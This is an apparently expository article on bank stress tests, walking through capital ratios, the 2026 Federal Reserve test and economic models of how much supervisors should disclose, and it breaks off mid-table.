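# Bank Stress Tests and the Regulator's Choice of How Much They Reveal

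## How a stress test works and how its designer controls what it reveals

A bank stress test calculates how much capital a bank would have left after a hypothetical economic crisis. Banks run these tests for their own purposes. In a supervisory stress test, a public authority that oversees banks designs the crisis scenario, applies it to many banks at once and usually publishes the results. Supervisory stress tests took their modern form during the financial crisis of 2007–09, after the usual measures of bank strength had given almost no warning. They are now a standard part of bank supervision in the United States, the euro area and Britain.

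The authority that runs a stress test also decides how deep the imagined recession goes, which assets lose value, how much capital a bank must still have at the end, and how much of this to publish. The result therefore depends on the authority's choices as well as on the banks. A harsh and detailed test can expose a weak bank while there is still time to repair it, but it can also start a panic that makes the bank fail. Economists and officials have argued since 2009 over how supervisors should use this discretion.

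### Capital and risk weights

A bank funds its loans and securities mostly with deposits and borrowing, which it must repay in full. The rest comes from shareholders, who have no right to repayment. This shareholder funding is the bank's capital, which is different from cash held in a vault. The legal scholar Kathryn Judge, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes capital as the equity that a bank uses to fund its operations. If a bank's loans lose value, its debts do not shrink, so the whole loss comes out of capital. Once capital is gone, further losses fall on the people who lent to the bank, which gives them a strong reason to withdraw their money before then.

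Bank A, an invented bank, has 80 of loans to companies, 40 of mortgages and 15 of government bonds. It owes depositors and other lenders 125, so its capital is the remaining 10. Supervisors give each asset a risk weight instead of dividing 10 by the total of 135, because a mortgage is safer than a loan to a company. In the simpler versions of the rules, a company loan counts in full, a mortgage counts for about half, and a bond issued by the bank's own government counts for nothing. Bank A's risk-weighted assets are therefore 80 + 20 + 0 = 100, and its capital ratio is 10 percent.

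Bank A needs no capital against its government bonds under this measure, even though their price can fall.

### The steps of a test

For the current American stress test, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, finalised a scenario in February. In this scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, the economy shrinks by 4.6 percent, and prices fall by 30 percent for houses, 39 percent for commercial property and 58 percent for shares. The Federal Reserve then ran the scenario and data supplied by the banks through its own models to project each bank's losses and income over nine quarters.

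The models projected losses of about $708 billion for the 32 banks together, 29 percent of them from credit cards, and $719 billion of revenue after running costs. The two nearly cancel over the whole period, but their timing differs, so the banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent in the fourth quarter before recovering to 12.7 percent by the end. Total risk-weighted assets hardly changed because the Federal Reserve assumes that a bank's assets stay broadly the same through the crisis.

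Supervisors compare the low point of each bank's capital ratio with a hurdle, the minimum ratio needed to pass. In the United States, the regulatory minimum for the strictest kind of capital is 4.5 percent, and all 32 banks stayed above it. The Federal Reserve then published ratios, losses and income for each bank by name, and loss rates for each type of loan.

In the last step, a bank that falls short usually has to build up capital, which it does, as Judge explains, by forgoing dividends and share buybacks. Some supervisors no longer announce a pass or a fail and instead turn the projected fall in a bank's capital ratio into an extra capital requirement for that bank. The Federal Reserve does this, but it decided to keep existing requirements in place until 2027 while it revised its models, so the 2026 results did not immediately change how much capital any bank must hold.

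A stress test's result depends on projected income as well as losses. If the models had projected no revenue for the 32 banks, $708 billion of losses would have lowered their combined capital ratio from 12.8 percent to roughly 7 percent, ignoring tax and existing provisions. Synchrony, a credit-card lender, had the highest loan loss rate in the test, 20.7 percent, but its ratio fell only from 12.6 to 12.5 percent because the models also projected $25.5 billion of revenue, against $16.7 billion set aside for bad loans. A designer could therefore make the result milder by raising projected income slightly, without changing the losses.

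### One bank, two verdicts

Bank A starts with capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100. In the scenario, it loses 4 on its loans and earns 1. That leaves it with capital of 7, a ratio of 7 percent, so it passes the 5 percent hurdle.

If the scenario also cuts the value of government bonds by a quarter, Bank A loses a further 3.75 on its holdings of 15, which leaves 3.25, and it fails. The bank is the same in both calculations, and a supervisor could defend either one. If the bank holds the bonds until they mature and the government pays, the fall in price never becomes a loss, and the accounts normally do not show one. If depositors leave and the bank has to sell, or the government does not pay in full, the loss is real. The treatment of government bonds became the most disputed part of the European tests of 2010 and 2011.

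Bank B, also invented, has the same loans, capital and income as Bank A, but it keeps 15 in cash where Bank A has bonds. Here are both banks under four test designs.

| Design of the test | Bank A (bonds) | Bank B (cash) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses of 4, hurdle 5% | 7% | 7% | Both pass |
| The same, plus a 25% write-down of bonds | 3.25% | 7% | A fails, B passes |
| Loan losses of 6.5, hurdle 5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | Both fail |
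| Loan losses of 4, hurdle 8% | 7% | 7% | Both fail |

A stress test's severity is the size of the losses that its scenario and rules impose, and its informativeness is how well the published result separates sound banks from weak ones. The table shows that a test can become more severe without becoming more informative. Raising loan losses from 4 to 6.5 makes the test much harsher, but an investor who reads the results still cannot tell Bank A from Bank B. Only the design that applies losses to bonds separates them, because the banks differ in their bonds.

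Suppose the crisis that actually threatens is a fall in government bond prices. Bank A is then weak, so its pass under the gentlest design is a false pass. Bank B is sound, so its fail under the two harsher designs without bonds is a false fail. Investors who rely on a false pass lend to a bank that may not repay them, and the bank puts off fixing its weaknesses. A false fail forces a sound bank to cut dividends or lending, and may frighten away its depositors. Moving the hurdle reduces one error only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, the supervisor has to measure something it was not measuring before.

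These definitions are hard to apply because nobody observes soundness directly. Whether a bank is sound or weak depends on the crises that might come, and the supervisor has to guess at those.

### The designer's levers

Severity is the designer's most visible control, but it can't be reduced to one number. The Federal Reserve's 2026 scenario had a shallower recession than its 2025 scenario (output fell 4.6 percent, against 7.8) but steeper falls in commercial property and share prices, so which test was harsher depends on what a bank owns. Interest rates fell in both scenarios, which raises the value of bonds that a bank already holds and adds to the capital of certain large banks. Rates fell by less in the 2026 scenario, so those gains were smaller. Rising rates would have produced losses on the same bonds.

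The choice of which assets the scenario affects decided one of the results described above. In the American test, only ten of the 32 banks, those with large trading, processing or custody businesses, faced the additional market shock or the sudden default of a trading partner. The designers judged that these dangers did not matter enough to include for the other banks.

Anyone can see the hurdle, which is a number, but the models are harder to inspect from outside. They turn an assumption such as "unemployment of 10 percent" into a loss on a particular loan book, and in 2026 their loss rates on commercial and industrial loans ranged from 3.4 percent at one bank to 48.5 percent at another. The Federal Reserve attributes such gaps to the kinds of loans each bank makes. This may well be right, but readers cannot check it without the models. The designers do not fully control the models either.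 In the 2025 test, the aggregate capital ratio of the 22 banks fell by 1.8 percentage points, less than in recent years, and the Federal Reserve attributed this partly to "unintended volatility" in its own models, according to Reg Report's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025). The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on 30 September that it had finalised changes meant to make the test more transparent and the resulting requirements less volatile.

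The choice of banks also affects the results, because an average can improve when the list of banks changes, even if no bank has become stronger. Ten more banks took part in 2026 than in 2025, since the smaller members of the group generally face the test only every other year. The Federal Reserve warns that the totals for the two years are therefore not fully comparable.

The amount of detail a supervisor publishes affects how much investors can learn from every other part of the test. In the 2026 American test, all 32 banks cleared the 4.5 percent hurdle, so the verdicts did not distinguish one bank from another, but the published capital ratios did. First Citizens fell from 11.2 to 6.7 percent, the lowest of the group, while the brokerage firm Charles Schwab never dropped below 32.2 percent. If the supervisor had published only that all banks passed, investors would have learned far less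 from the same test.

A test that every bank passes is not necessarily lenient. American banks built up a great deal of capital after 2009, and perhaps all 32 are sound. The reader needs to know whether a weak bank would have failed, which depends on the test's design.

### Persuading an audience that knows the design

Investors discount a pass on an easy stress test, which limits how much a supervisor can make banks look better by easing the test. The theory of Bayesian persuasion is a way to work out how much the supervisor can still influence investors' beliefs. In this theory, a sender chooses in advance what a test will reveal, and the audience knows the design and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability.

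*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduces the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and convict 30 percent if the investigation always uncovered the truth. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Although the judge knows exactly how he set it up, she convicts 60 percent of defendants, half of whom are innocent.

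Suppose there are 40 banks, of which 24 (60 percent) are sound and 16 are weak. Investors know these proportions but not which bank is which, and they will fund a bank only if they are at least 80 percent sure it is sound. Without a test, every bank looks 60 percent likely to be sound, so none gets funding. If the supervisor reveals each bank's condition, only the 24 sound banks get funding.

The supervisor could also design a test that passes all 24 sound banks and 6 of the 16 weak ones, or 37.5 percent of them. Of the 30 banks that pass, 24 are sound, which is exactly 80 percent, so investors fund all 30. Three quarters of the banks then have funding instead of three fifths. Investors are not making a mistake, because they know that six of the 30 are weak, but not which six, and at those odds they are just willing to lend.

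If a seventh weak bank passes, the share of sound banks among those that pass drops to 24 in 31, about 77 percent, and investors fund none of them. If all 40 banks pass, the result tells investors nothing new, so they still see a 60 percent chance that any given bank is sound and again fund none.

Suppose a share *p* of banks is sound and investors fund a bank only if they think it is sound with probability at least *t*, where *t* is above *p*. The supervisor can then pass up to a fraction *p*(1 − *t*) / [*t*(1 − *p*)] of the weak banks, and a share *p*/*t* of all banks gets funding. If *p* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.8, 37.5 percent of weak banks pass and 75 percent of all banks get funding. With the judge's 0.3 and 0.5, the figures are three sevenths and 60 percent. The limit exists because investors' beliefs after the test must average to their belief before it, which is the only constraint probability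 places on the supervisor. In the first example, investors give three quarters of the banks an 80 percent chance of being sound and the rest no chance, which averages to the original 60 percent.

Investors are indifferent about every bank they fund, so they end up no better off than with no test. The judge is in the same position. She would be right 70 percent of the time if she acquitted everyone, and she is still right 70 percent of the time with the prosecutor's investigation. The benefit goes to the sender, which in the banking case is the supervisor. The supervisor may have good public reasons for wanting weak banks to have funding, because a weak bank with money may recover and its collapse might pull down others. However, a weak bank that gets funding may also go on to lose more.

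Instead of drawing lots among weak banks, real supervisors can get a similar effect by setting a hurdle low enough for the least weak to clear. *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) applies the theory to banks that differ by degree. In its model, a bank suffers a sudden loss if its resources fall below a critical level, and banks can insure one another against this. When banks on average look too weak for such insurance, the regulator gives a high score to all the strong banks and to some weak ones, chosen so that the group's average just meets the critical level. As an invented example, suppose the critical level is 5 and five banks have resources of 7, 6, 4, 3 and 2. The first four average 5, so they can insure one another under a common high score. The bank with 2 would pull the average below 5, so it gets the low score and is left out of the insurance.

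All of this assumes that the audience knows the design and that the designer keeps to it. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge sees which investigation the prosecutor chose, and the prosecutor has to report the outcome honestly. Once a bank supervisor has seen the results of its calculations, it may be tempted to depart from the design and pass a seventh weak bank that is close to the hurdle. If investors suspect this, the passes of the other thirty lose their value too. In the extreme case where the prosecutor can say anything he likes after the investigation, the judge ignores him and acquits everyone.

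Kamenica (2019) notes that the theory gives the sender more power to commit than other models of communication do, and argues that this is closer to how the institution works in most applications. This is partly true of stress tests. A scenario fixed in February limits what the supervisor can do when results appear in June, but the supervisor keeps discretion inside its unpublished models. Volatility that the designers did not intend fits neither the assumption of strong commitment nor that of weaker commitment.

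*Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024) proves that a regulator cannot gain by keeping the audience unsure of a test's design when the audience has only two actions, such as funding a bank or refusing. With a third action, the regulator sometimes can. In the paper's example, the banking sector is equally likely to be in good or bad health, and an investor chooses between two useful investments and a harmful speculation that pays off when banks are in trouble. An investor who was certain that banks were in trouble would speculate. To prevent this, a regulator whose test is known must also give the bad result in a quarter of the cases where banks are healthy. If the regulator instead leaves open whether the test is fully informative or uninformative, an investor who dislikes unknown odds gives extra weight to the chance that a bad result means nothing,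 and doesn't speculate. The regulator can then use the informative test more than three-quarters of the time.

### Reassurance and discovery

Stress tests have two aims, reassurance and discovery. Reassurance means calming an audience, which matters to banks because of runs. In a run, depositors and short-term lenders withdraw together because each expects the others to, and a bank that would otherwise have survived can fail. Discovery means finding out what is wrong so that someone can fix it.

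In the 40-bank example, the aims conflict. Full disclosure identifies all 16 weak banks and leaves 24 banks with funding, while the persuasive design identifies 10 of the 16 and leaves 30 with funding. The better choice depends on what happens to the six weak banks that passed and what would have happened if the test had exposed them. Supervisors have reason to fear the effects of exposure. Judge observes that they hesitate to run any public exercise that might reveal bad news unless they can contain the damage, as the American authorities could in 2009. When they can, a test can serve both aims, because a bank that fails gets new capital and investors have less reason to flee.

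Several kinds of evidence bear on how supervisors have chosen how much to reveal, and each has its own weakness. Researchers use formal models to work out what a supervisor ought to reveal, but the answers hold only under the modeller's assumptions. Official documents record the scenarios, hurdles and results of the American test of 2009 and the European tests that followed, along with later reforms, but the authorities wrote many of these documents about their own work. Abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that the market's overall movement does not explain, give some indication of whether investors learned anything. Later bank failures, capital estimates by outsiders and laboratory experiments offer a check on the verdicts. Governments have also begun to test what AI models can do, and Judge's account of bank tests is part of an effort to draw lessons for that work from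 other fields. How many of the lessons hold depends on whether an AI test has anything like a capital ratio, a hurdle, or money set aside for those that fail.

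## Formal models of whether to reveal more in a crisis or in calm times

Investors in the example of 40 banks began by believing that 60 percent of them were sound. They would be more optimistic in a boom and less so in a crisis, so a supervisor has to decide whether to reveal more when confidence is high or when it is low. In most of the models economists have built of this choice, the best policy is to stay silent in calm times and disclose in a crisis. In one model, disclosure is also best in very good times. The models differ on whether a supervisor would follow its own best policy once a crisis came.

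### How disclosure can destroy insurance

Suppose a hundred households know that lightning will burn down exactly one of their houses, but not whose. They can agree to share the loss. If somebody announces which house will burn before they agree, the other 99 households have no reason to join, and the owner of that house bears the whole loss. The announcement is accurate, but it removes the insurance without preventing the fire. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after Jack Hirshleifer, who described it in 1971.

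Goldstein and Leitner apply the effect to banks that need a minimum amount of cash, which they set at 1. Each bank owns one asset, and the regulator can forecast part of what the asset will bring in. The rest is an unforeseeable shock that averages zero. A bank earns an extra profit only if it ends up with at least 1. The threshold can stand for a debt that falls due, the smallest sum that a profitable project needs, or the point at which depositors run.

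A bank can insure itself against the shock by selling the asset beforehand. Buyers pay what they expect the asset to bring in, given what the regulator has published. If they offer at least 1, the bank sells and is certain to meet the threshold. If they offer less, selling would guarantee that the bank falls short, so it keeps the asset and hopes for a favorable shock.

Suppose half the banks have a forecast of 1.2 and half have a forecast of 0.9 (the numbers in this and the following examples are invented unless a source is named). Buyers who cannot tell the two types apart offer 1.05, every bank sells, and every bank clears the threshold. If the regulator publishes the forecasts, buyers offer the weaker banks only 0.9. Those banks keep their assets, and some fall below the threshold. The stronger banks now get 1.2 instead of 1.05, but they were already safe, and their gain comes at the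 weaker banks' expense.

When the average bank is worth at least 1, which Goldstein and Leitner call normal times, the regulator need not disclose anything. Full disclosure is harmless only if even the weakest bank is worth at least 1. If all 32 American banks that cleared the hurdle in 2026 really were sound, publishing their capital ratios did not threaten the insurance that banks get when investors cannot tell them apart.

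### Which weak banks get the good grade in bad times

Adding a third type of bank, equally common and with a forecast of 0.7, turns the example into a crisis by lowering the average forecast to 0.93. If the regulator discloses nothing, buyers offer 0.93, and every bank, even the strongest, faces the shock uninsured. Full disclosure would let the banks with a forecast of 1.2 sell but leave the other two types uninsured.

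The regulator does better with the two grades described earlier, in which the strong banks share the high grade with enough weaker ones to bring the average down to 1. Each 1.2 bank adds a surplus of 0.2, while each 0.9 bank uses up 0.1 and each 0.7 bank uses up 0.3. The surplus is therefore enough for all the 0.9 banks and a third of the 0.7 banks, or for two thirds of the 0.7 banks and none of the 0.9 banks.

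The better choice is the one that prevents more banks from falling short. For a bank with forecast *θ* and shock *ε*, Goldstein and Leitner divide the probability that the bank would fall below 1 without insurance by the surplus that it uses up:

*G*(*θ*) = Pr(*ε* < 1 − *θ*) / (1 − *θ*)

The regulator gives the high grade to the types of bank with the highest ratio until the surplus runs out. A weaker bank is more likely to fall short but also costs more to insure, so its ratio can be higher or lower than a stronger bank's.

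The table compares a bell-shaped shock, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, with a rare disaster. Under the rare disaster, the asset brings in 0.15 more than forecast with a probability of 70%, 0.35 more with a probability of 10%, and 0.7 less with a probability of 20%. The last two columns show how many weaker banks insurance keeps above the threshold, per hundred banks of each type.

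| Shock | Chance that a 0.9 bank falls short | Chance that a 0.7 bank falls short | Saved if 0.9 banks come first | Saved if only 0.7 banks get help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 60% | 77% | 86 | 52 |
| Rare disaster | 20% | 90% | 50 | 60 |

With the bell-shaped shock, the regulator should insure the 0.9 banks first, using an ordinary pass mark and a lottery for the 0.7 banks at the margin. The rare disaster reverses the order. A 0.9 bank usually gets past 1 without help, because a small gain is the normal outcome, while a 0.7 bank seldom does. The regulator therefore gives every 0.9 bank the low grade and gives the high grade to two thirds of the 0.7 banks, chosen by lot. An investor who took the high grade as proof of strength would be wrong about those 0.7 banks but right about the average of the high-grade group, which sets the price.

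The case for a simple pass mark depends partly on how shocks are distributed. Goldstein and Leitner show that a pass mark is best when shocks follow a normal or uniform distribution, and also when stronger banks have sufficiently better investment opportunities. But stress tests exist because of large, rare losses, and there are few on record from which to estimate the distribution.

### Banks that know their own condition

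In the models so far, banks know no more about themselves than buyers do. This may be true when the danger comes from a bank's links to other banks, which a regulator can see and the bank can't. More often a bank knows its own loans well, and then a strong bank may refuse to subsidise weak ones.

Suppose the extra profit for reaching the threshold is 0.5, and a 1.2 bank faces the rare disaster. If it keeps its asset, it falls short of the threshold two times in ten, which costs it 0.1 on average. It will therefore sell for 1.1 but not for 1. Each strong bank now contributes a surplus of 0.1 instead of 0.2, and the regulator has to lift each weak bank to 1.1 instead of 1, so the surplus covers a quarter of the 0.7 banks, down from two thirds.

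Disclosing nothing no longer works in the calm example either. The 1.2 banks now turn down the 1.05 that buyers offered every bank. Only the 0.9 banks would remain, so buyers would offer 0.9 and no bank would have insurance. This is adverse selection, in which a market fails because buyers cannot tell good assets from bad. To keep the 1.2 banks in the market, the regulator has to group them with only half of the 0.9 banks. Some disclosure can therefore be necessary even in normal times.

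When strong banks differ, each has its own minimum price and the regulator needs several grades. The best arrangement groups the weakest of the insured banks with the strongest banks, and the slightly weak with the slightly strong, because a higher price raises the cost of insuring the weakest banks by the smallest proportion. Selling at 1.1 instead of 1 doubles the cost of insuring a 0.9 bank, from 0.1 to 0.2, but raises the cost of insuring a 0.7 bank by only a third, from 0.3 to 0.4. Kolotilin, Corrao and Wolitzky (2022), in *Persuasion with Non-Linear Preferences*, find the same pattern outside banking, for example when a politician draws electoral districts that combine extreme supporters with equally extreme opponents.

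This arrangement can leave a 0.7 bank with more cash than a 0.9 bank, so a 0.9 bank could gain by damaging itself before the test. Goldstein and Leitner therefore solve another version in which banks can throw away value and the regulator cannot draw lots. In that version, the best policy gives the weakest banks no insurance, banks in the middle one shared grade, and the strongest banks one or more higher grades. If the strong banks' minimum prices are far apart, full disclosure can be the only policy that works.

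### Announcing bad times by disclosing

Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta (2015), in *Transparency in the Financial System*, start from bank runs instead of insurance and reach similar advice. They argue that disclosing information about individual banks stabilizes the system in a crisis but destabilizes it in normal times. Their 2012 working paper of the same title explains the mechanism in detail.

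In the working paper, investors can withdraw their money from a bank early or leave it in. Early withdrawals force the bank to cut its investments short, so the more investors leave, the less the others earn. A borderline investor doesn't know how many others will leave and acts as if half of them will. Investors therefore stay only if the bank's expected return is at least half of what a complete run would cost.

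Suppose a complete run lowers returns by 10 percentage points, so investors stay if they expect at least 5 percent. Good banks earn 7 percent and weak banks 1 percent. Investors know how many banks are good, but not which ones. If 80 percent are good, the average return is 5.8 percent and everybody stays. Publishing each bank's condition would then start runs on the weak fifth, which would be pure waste because even weak banks earn something if investors stay. If only half are good, the average return is 4 percent and investors run on every bank unless the regulator identifies the good ones. Without disclosure, investors stay only if at least two thirds of banks are good, since the average return is then at least 5 percent.

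The policy is harder to carry out if only the regulator knows what share of banks are good. Suppose investors think every share from none to all is equally likely. The regulator then does best by promising to disclose if the share is below one third and to stay silent otherwise. Investors who hear nothing know that the share is between one third and all, or two thirds on average, which is just enough to keep them from running.

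When the news is bad, however, the regulator has a reason to break this promise. If only a fifth of the banks are good, disclosure saves that fifth and loses the rest. Silence would save every bank, because investors who expect disclosure in bad times would infer that at least a third are good. But investors can foresee this temptation. If they expect silence in every case, they learn nothing from it, expect the overall average return of 4 percent, and run.

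The working paper emphasises the risk of too much disclosure, while the published article emphasises too little. In the working paper, when returns are as low as in this example, the only stable outcome is that the regulator always discloses, and weak banks lose their funding even when nearly every bank is good. Banks in the example would return 3.7 percent on average if the regulator kept its promise, and 3.5 percent if it always disclosed. The abstract of the 2015 article warns of "excess opacity" that makes a systemic crisis more likely. The direction of the error is sensitive to details even within the working paper. When expected returns are higher, the regulator might end up always disclosing or never disclosing, depending on what investors would conclude if it were unexpectedly silent.

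As a remedy, Bouvard and colleagues suggest that an independent body could apply a fixed rule. Constant disclosure leads to frequent runs on a few banks, while a less open rule leads to rarer runs that can hit the whole system. If investors would keep funding the average bank without any news, constant disclosure becomes more attractive the faster they learn about trouble from other sources, because withholding information then conceals less from them.

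Officials have made the calm-time argument too. Bouvard and colleagues quote a March 2010 speech by Federal Reserve governor Daniel Tarullo, who thought that revealing banks' needs under stress in normal times, without public capital behind them, might be "unnecessarily destabilizing". They also note that Spain, whose banks had trouble borrowing, pressed for publication of the 2010 European results while Germany hesitated. The contrast fits their model, but it would also fit any account in which banks that already cannot borrow have less to lose.

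A regulator might also bias the results it publishes. In *Transparency in the Financial System*, the regulator can withhold facts but does not falsify them. *Rollover risk and stress test credibility* considers a regulator that can bias its report at a cost. The higher that cost, the more credible the regulator is. Biasing the overall result may prevent failures if the regulator is credible enough. A regulator with little credibility cannot stop a general run this way, so it has to publish results for each bank, true or not, and accept runs on some banks.

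### Silence that lasts

Investors in these models decide only once whether to stay, but real banks renew their short-term debt repeatedly, and the regulator's silence at one renewal affects what lenders believe and charge at the next. *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* (Carré, 2019) models a bank whose asset can switch between a good and a bad state, and whose debt new creditors must refinance in every period until the asset pays out. The regulator observes the state only in some periods. Unless it has committed to publishing everything, it announces good news and conceals bad news.

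Creditors at first charge less under this policy, because no bad announcement can start a run before the bank repays them. They grow suspicious as the silence goes on. In Carré's baseline case, the regulator observes the state half the time, and a good asset has a 3 percent chance of turning bad in each period. By Carré's formulas, after four periods without news, creditors put the probability that the asset is still good at 89 percent if the regulator must publish everything, and at 52 percent if it may hide bad news. Creditors may then run on a sound bank that the regulator has not examined lately, which Carré calls a credibility run. In simulations of the baseline case, runs occur 16.2 percent of the time when the regulator may conceal bad news and 14.1 percent when it may not.

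Carré agrees that opacity helps when banks' prospects are strong, but shows that the number of runs is a poor measure of the damage they do. When the regulator must publish everything, the frequency of runs rises from 12.9 to 15.1 percent if it observes the state in every period instead of one in five. Yet the expected value left for the bank's owners also rises, from 44.3 to 44.7, because runs under full information hit banks whose assets have already gone bad and that therefore have less value to lose.

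Carré concludes that a regulator should commit to publishing unless it can rarely observe the banks. Carré proves this only for regulators that observe nearly everything and relies on simulations for the rest. In the cases Carré tabulates, mandatory publication does better even when the regulator sees the state in only one period out of five.

In *Informational Puts*, Koh, Sanguanmoo and Uzui (2024) find that a policymaker does better to stay silent as long as people behave as it wishes. Their model covers any situation in which people prefer to do what others do, such as creditors deciding whether to run, and each person can change course only at random moments. If too many start to leave, the policymaker releases a public signal that will very probably raise confidence a little but has a small chance of lowering it by more. For instance, if creditors think a bank has a 50 percent chance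 of being sound, the signal could raise this to 52 percent ten times in eleven and lower it to 30 percent once in eleven, which averages to 50.

A series of such signals can make staying the best choice whatever others do. People who foresee this have no reason to leave, so the policymaker may never have to release anything. The policymaker will also want to keep its promise. Because no signal is conclusive, even an unlucky one leaves enough confidence for the policy to keep working.

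Koh and colleagues' model depends on people leaving gradually, as creditors do when their loans come due on different dates. If depositors can all withdraw within a day, a supervisor has no time to respond with new information. The American stress test, for example, takes from February to June. The model also requires that the policymaker can produce a signal whose design everybody understands. In Carré's model, by contrast, creditors become suspicious because they know the regulator may be withholding bad news.

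### Banks that prepare for the test

Banks can also change what they own because they expect a test. In the preliminary paper *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification*, Dogra and Rhee (2017) let banks choose between a standard project and a diversifying project that pays off in a different kind of crisis. Other banks are bad, and their projects never pay. The regulator understands only one kind of crisis well, so it can use its test to identify standard banks but cannot tell a diversifying bank from a bad one.

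Once the banks have chosen their projects, publishing the results restores funding to the standard banks if investors were refusing to fund any bank, and otherwise does no harm. But banks that expect publication choose the standard project in order to pass, so a crisis of the other kind hits nearly all of them together. A regulator that could commit to a policy in advance would therefore sometimes keep the results secret.

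Dogra and Rhee find that the regulator should publish stress test results when there are very many bad banks or very few, but not in between. When there are many, no bank gets funding without the test. When there are few, investors can guess that a bank that fails is probably a diversifying one. They fund it because such banks are scarce and pay off when the others do not, and this encourages banks to diversify. Between these extremes, failing does enough damage that banks avoid the diversifying project.

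This advice contradicts the other models on what to do in the calmest times. The regulator's temptation is also different, since the regulator in Bouvard and colleagues' working paper promises to disclose and later wants to conceal, while Dogra and Rhee's promises to conceal and later wants to disclose.

### Which assumptions decide, and what the models leave open

In the models of insurance, runs and diversification alike, revealing more helps in a deep crisis because investors abandon a bank that looks average once the average is bad enough. Identifying the good banks then saves some of them and does little harm, since the weak ones were about to lose their funding anyway.

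For calm times, the advice depends on the model's assumptions. Silence works best if its only effect is to protect weak banks. It works less well if strong banks know they are strong and opt out, or if creditors suspect that the regulator is hiding something. Bouvard and colleagues also assume that even weak banks earn a positive return, so every run is wasteful. They acknowledge that if some banks deserved to close, regulators would have another reason to disclose in a crisis.

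Goldstein and Leitner's main model leaves out the possibility that a bank takes bigger risks because the regulator's silence protects it. It therefore omits market discipline, an important argument for disclosure in calm times. Investors who can see a bank's weakness may press the bank to fix it before a crisis. Goldstein and Leitner mention this benefit when they review other research, but do not include it in the model.

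A supervisor cannot use any of these models to determine whether times are calm. Goldstein and Leitner define times as normal if the average bank is above the threshold, and they assume that everyone knows how many banks there are of each type. A real supervisor observes neither the threshold nor investors' opinion of the average bank, and may discover that confidence has fallen too low only when a run begins. The models' numbers are also illustrative. Carré's asset pays 100 or nothing, and nobody has fitted these models to actual banks to estimate the loss from disclosing too much or too little.

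Supervisors' practice does not settle the matter either. The Federal Reserve published detailed results in the crisis of 2009, as nearly all the models advise, but it has kept publishing in calmer years. This fits Dogra and Rhee's advice for very good times. It also fits the working paper by Bouvard and colleagues, in which a regulator that cannot commit to a policy in advance ends up always disclosing. A simpler explanation is that an American law passed after the crisis requires regular tests. The success of disclosure in 2009 is also hard to interpret because, as Goldstein and Leitner themselves note, the government had guaranteed capital to banks that could not raise it privately. They think the main purpose of publishing the results was probably to convince investors that this guarantee was credible.

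## Formal models of public money as a condition for candid tests

In the models described so far, the regulator can reveal information but cannot spend money. A government that tests banks in a crisis may also be able to spend money to protect the creditors of the banks it exposes. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a government that chooses both how much to reveal and how much to spend. Other things equal, a government with stronger public finances runs a more informative test, and it may end up spending less on its banks than one with weaker finances.

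### Why disclosure restarts lending and starts runs

Each bank in the model is either sound or weak and knows which it is. Outsiders know only how many banks are sound. Depositors can withdraw early or wait for a larger repayment. Surviving banks can then invest in a new project, but they have to borrow the money.

In an invented example that meets the model's conditions, a sound bank's existing assets will bring in 10 and a weak bank's only 1. Depositors can take out 1 early, or wait and collect 1.6 if the bank can pay. A bank that has to sell its assets early gets a fifth of their value. The new project costs 1.6 and pays 10 one time in five, or 2 on average, so each project that goes ahead adds an average of 0.4 to the economy.

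A depositor who expects all the others to run can join them and get 1 from a sound bank or 0.2 from a weak one, or wait and get 1.6 from a sound bank or nothing from a weak one. The depositor gains 0.6 by waiting if the bank is sound and loses 0.2 if it is weak, so depositors are sure to stay only if they think the bank has at least a 25 percent chance of being sound. Below that level a run is possible, and Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that it happens.

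New lenders need more confidence than depositors do. A sound bank always repays, so it won't borrow at more than 25 percent interest, which is the project's average return. A weak bank repays only if the project succeeds. On a loan of 1.6 at 25 percent, a lender earns 0.4 from a sound bank and loses 1.2 on average on a weak one, so lenders break even when 75 percent of the banks in a group are sound. If fewer are sound, lenders have to charge more and the sound banks stop borrowing. The weak ones still borrow, because their owners lose nothing if the project fails. The "lemons" in the title refer to this adverse selection.

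For the general case, let *D* be what the bank owes patient depositors, *A_L* a weak bank's assets, δ the share of value lost in an early sale, *k* the project's cost, *V* its payoff and *q* its chance of success. The two thresholds are:

Depositors stay: (1 − δ)*A_L* / [*D* − 1 + (1 − δ)*A_L*]

Sound banks borrow: (*k*/*qV* − *q*) / (1 − *q*)

Faria-e-Castro and colleagues assume that the threshold for lending is higher than the threshold for runs, because in practice markets freeze before banks suffer runs. Between the two thresholds, depositors stay but good projects go unfunded. In most of the run models in the previous section, a regulator has little reason to disclose until investors are about to abandon every bank. In this model, disclosure can help earlier by restarting lending.

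### Three tests of the same banks

The government designs its test by choosing two probabilities. *p_g* is the chance that a sound bank gets the good grade, and *p_b* is the chance that a weak bank gets the bad grade. Investors know both numbers, as in Bayesian persuasion.

Suppose that 45 of 100 banks are sound. With no test, every bank looks 45 percent likely to be sound. Depositors stay, but the 45 sound banks do not invest, and the economy loses 45 × 0.4 = 18.

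A limited test avoids all runs. It gives the good grade to 30 sound and 10 weak banks, so 75 percent of that group is sound, the minimum lenders require. The other 15 sound banks share the bad grade with 45 weak ones, so 25 percent of that group is sound, just enough to keep depositors from running. Only those 15 sound banks miss their projects, so the loss falls to 6.

A maximal test gives the good grade to all 45 sound banks and to 15 weak ones. All the sound banks can borrow, but investors know that the other 40 banks are weak, and those banks' depositors run. Each of the 40 loses 0.8 in the early sale and 0.4 from the missed project, so the total loss is 48.

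| Test | Good grade | Bad grade | Loss without public money | Loss with guarantees, γ = 0.02 | Loss with guarantees, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 18 | 18 | 18 |
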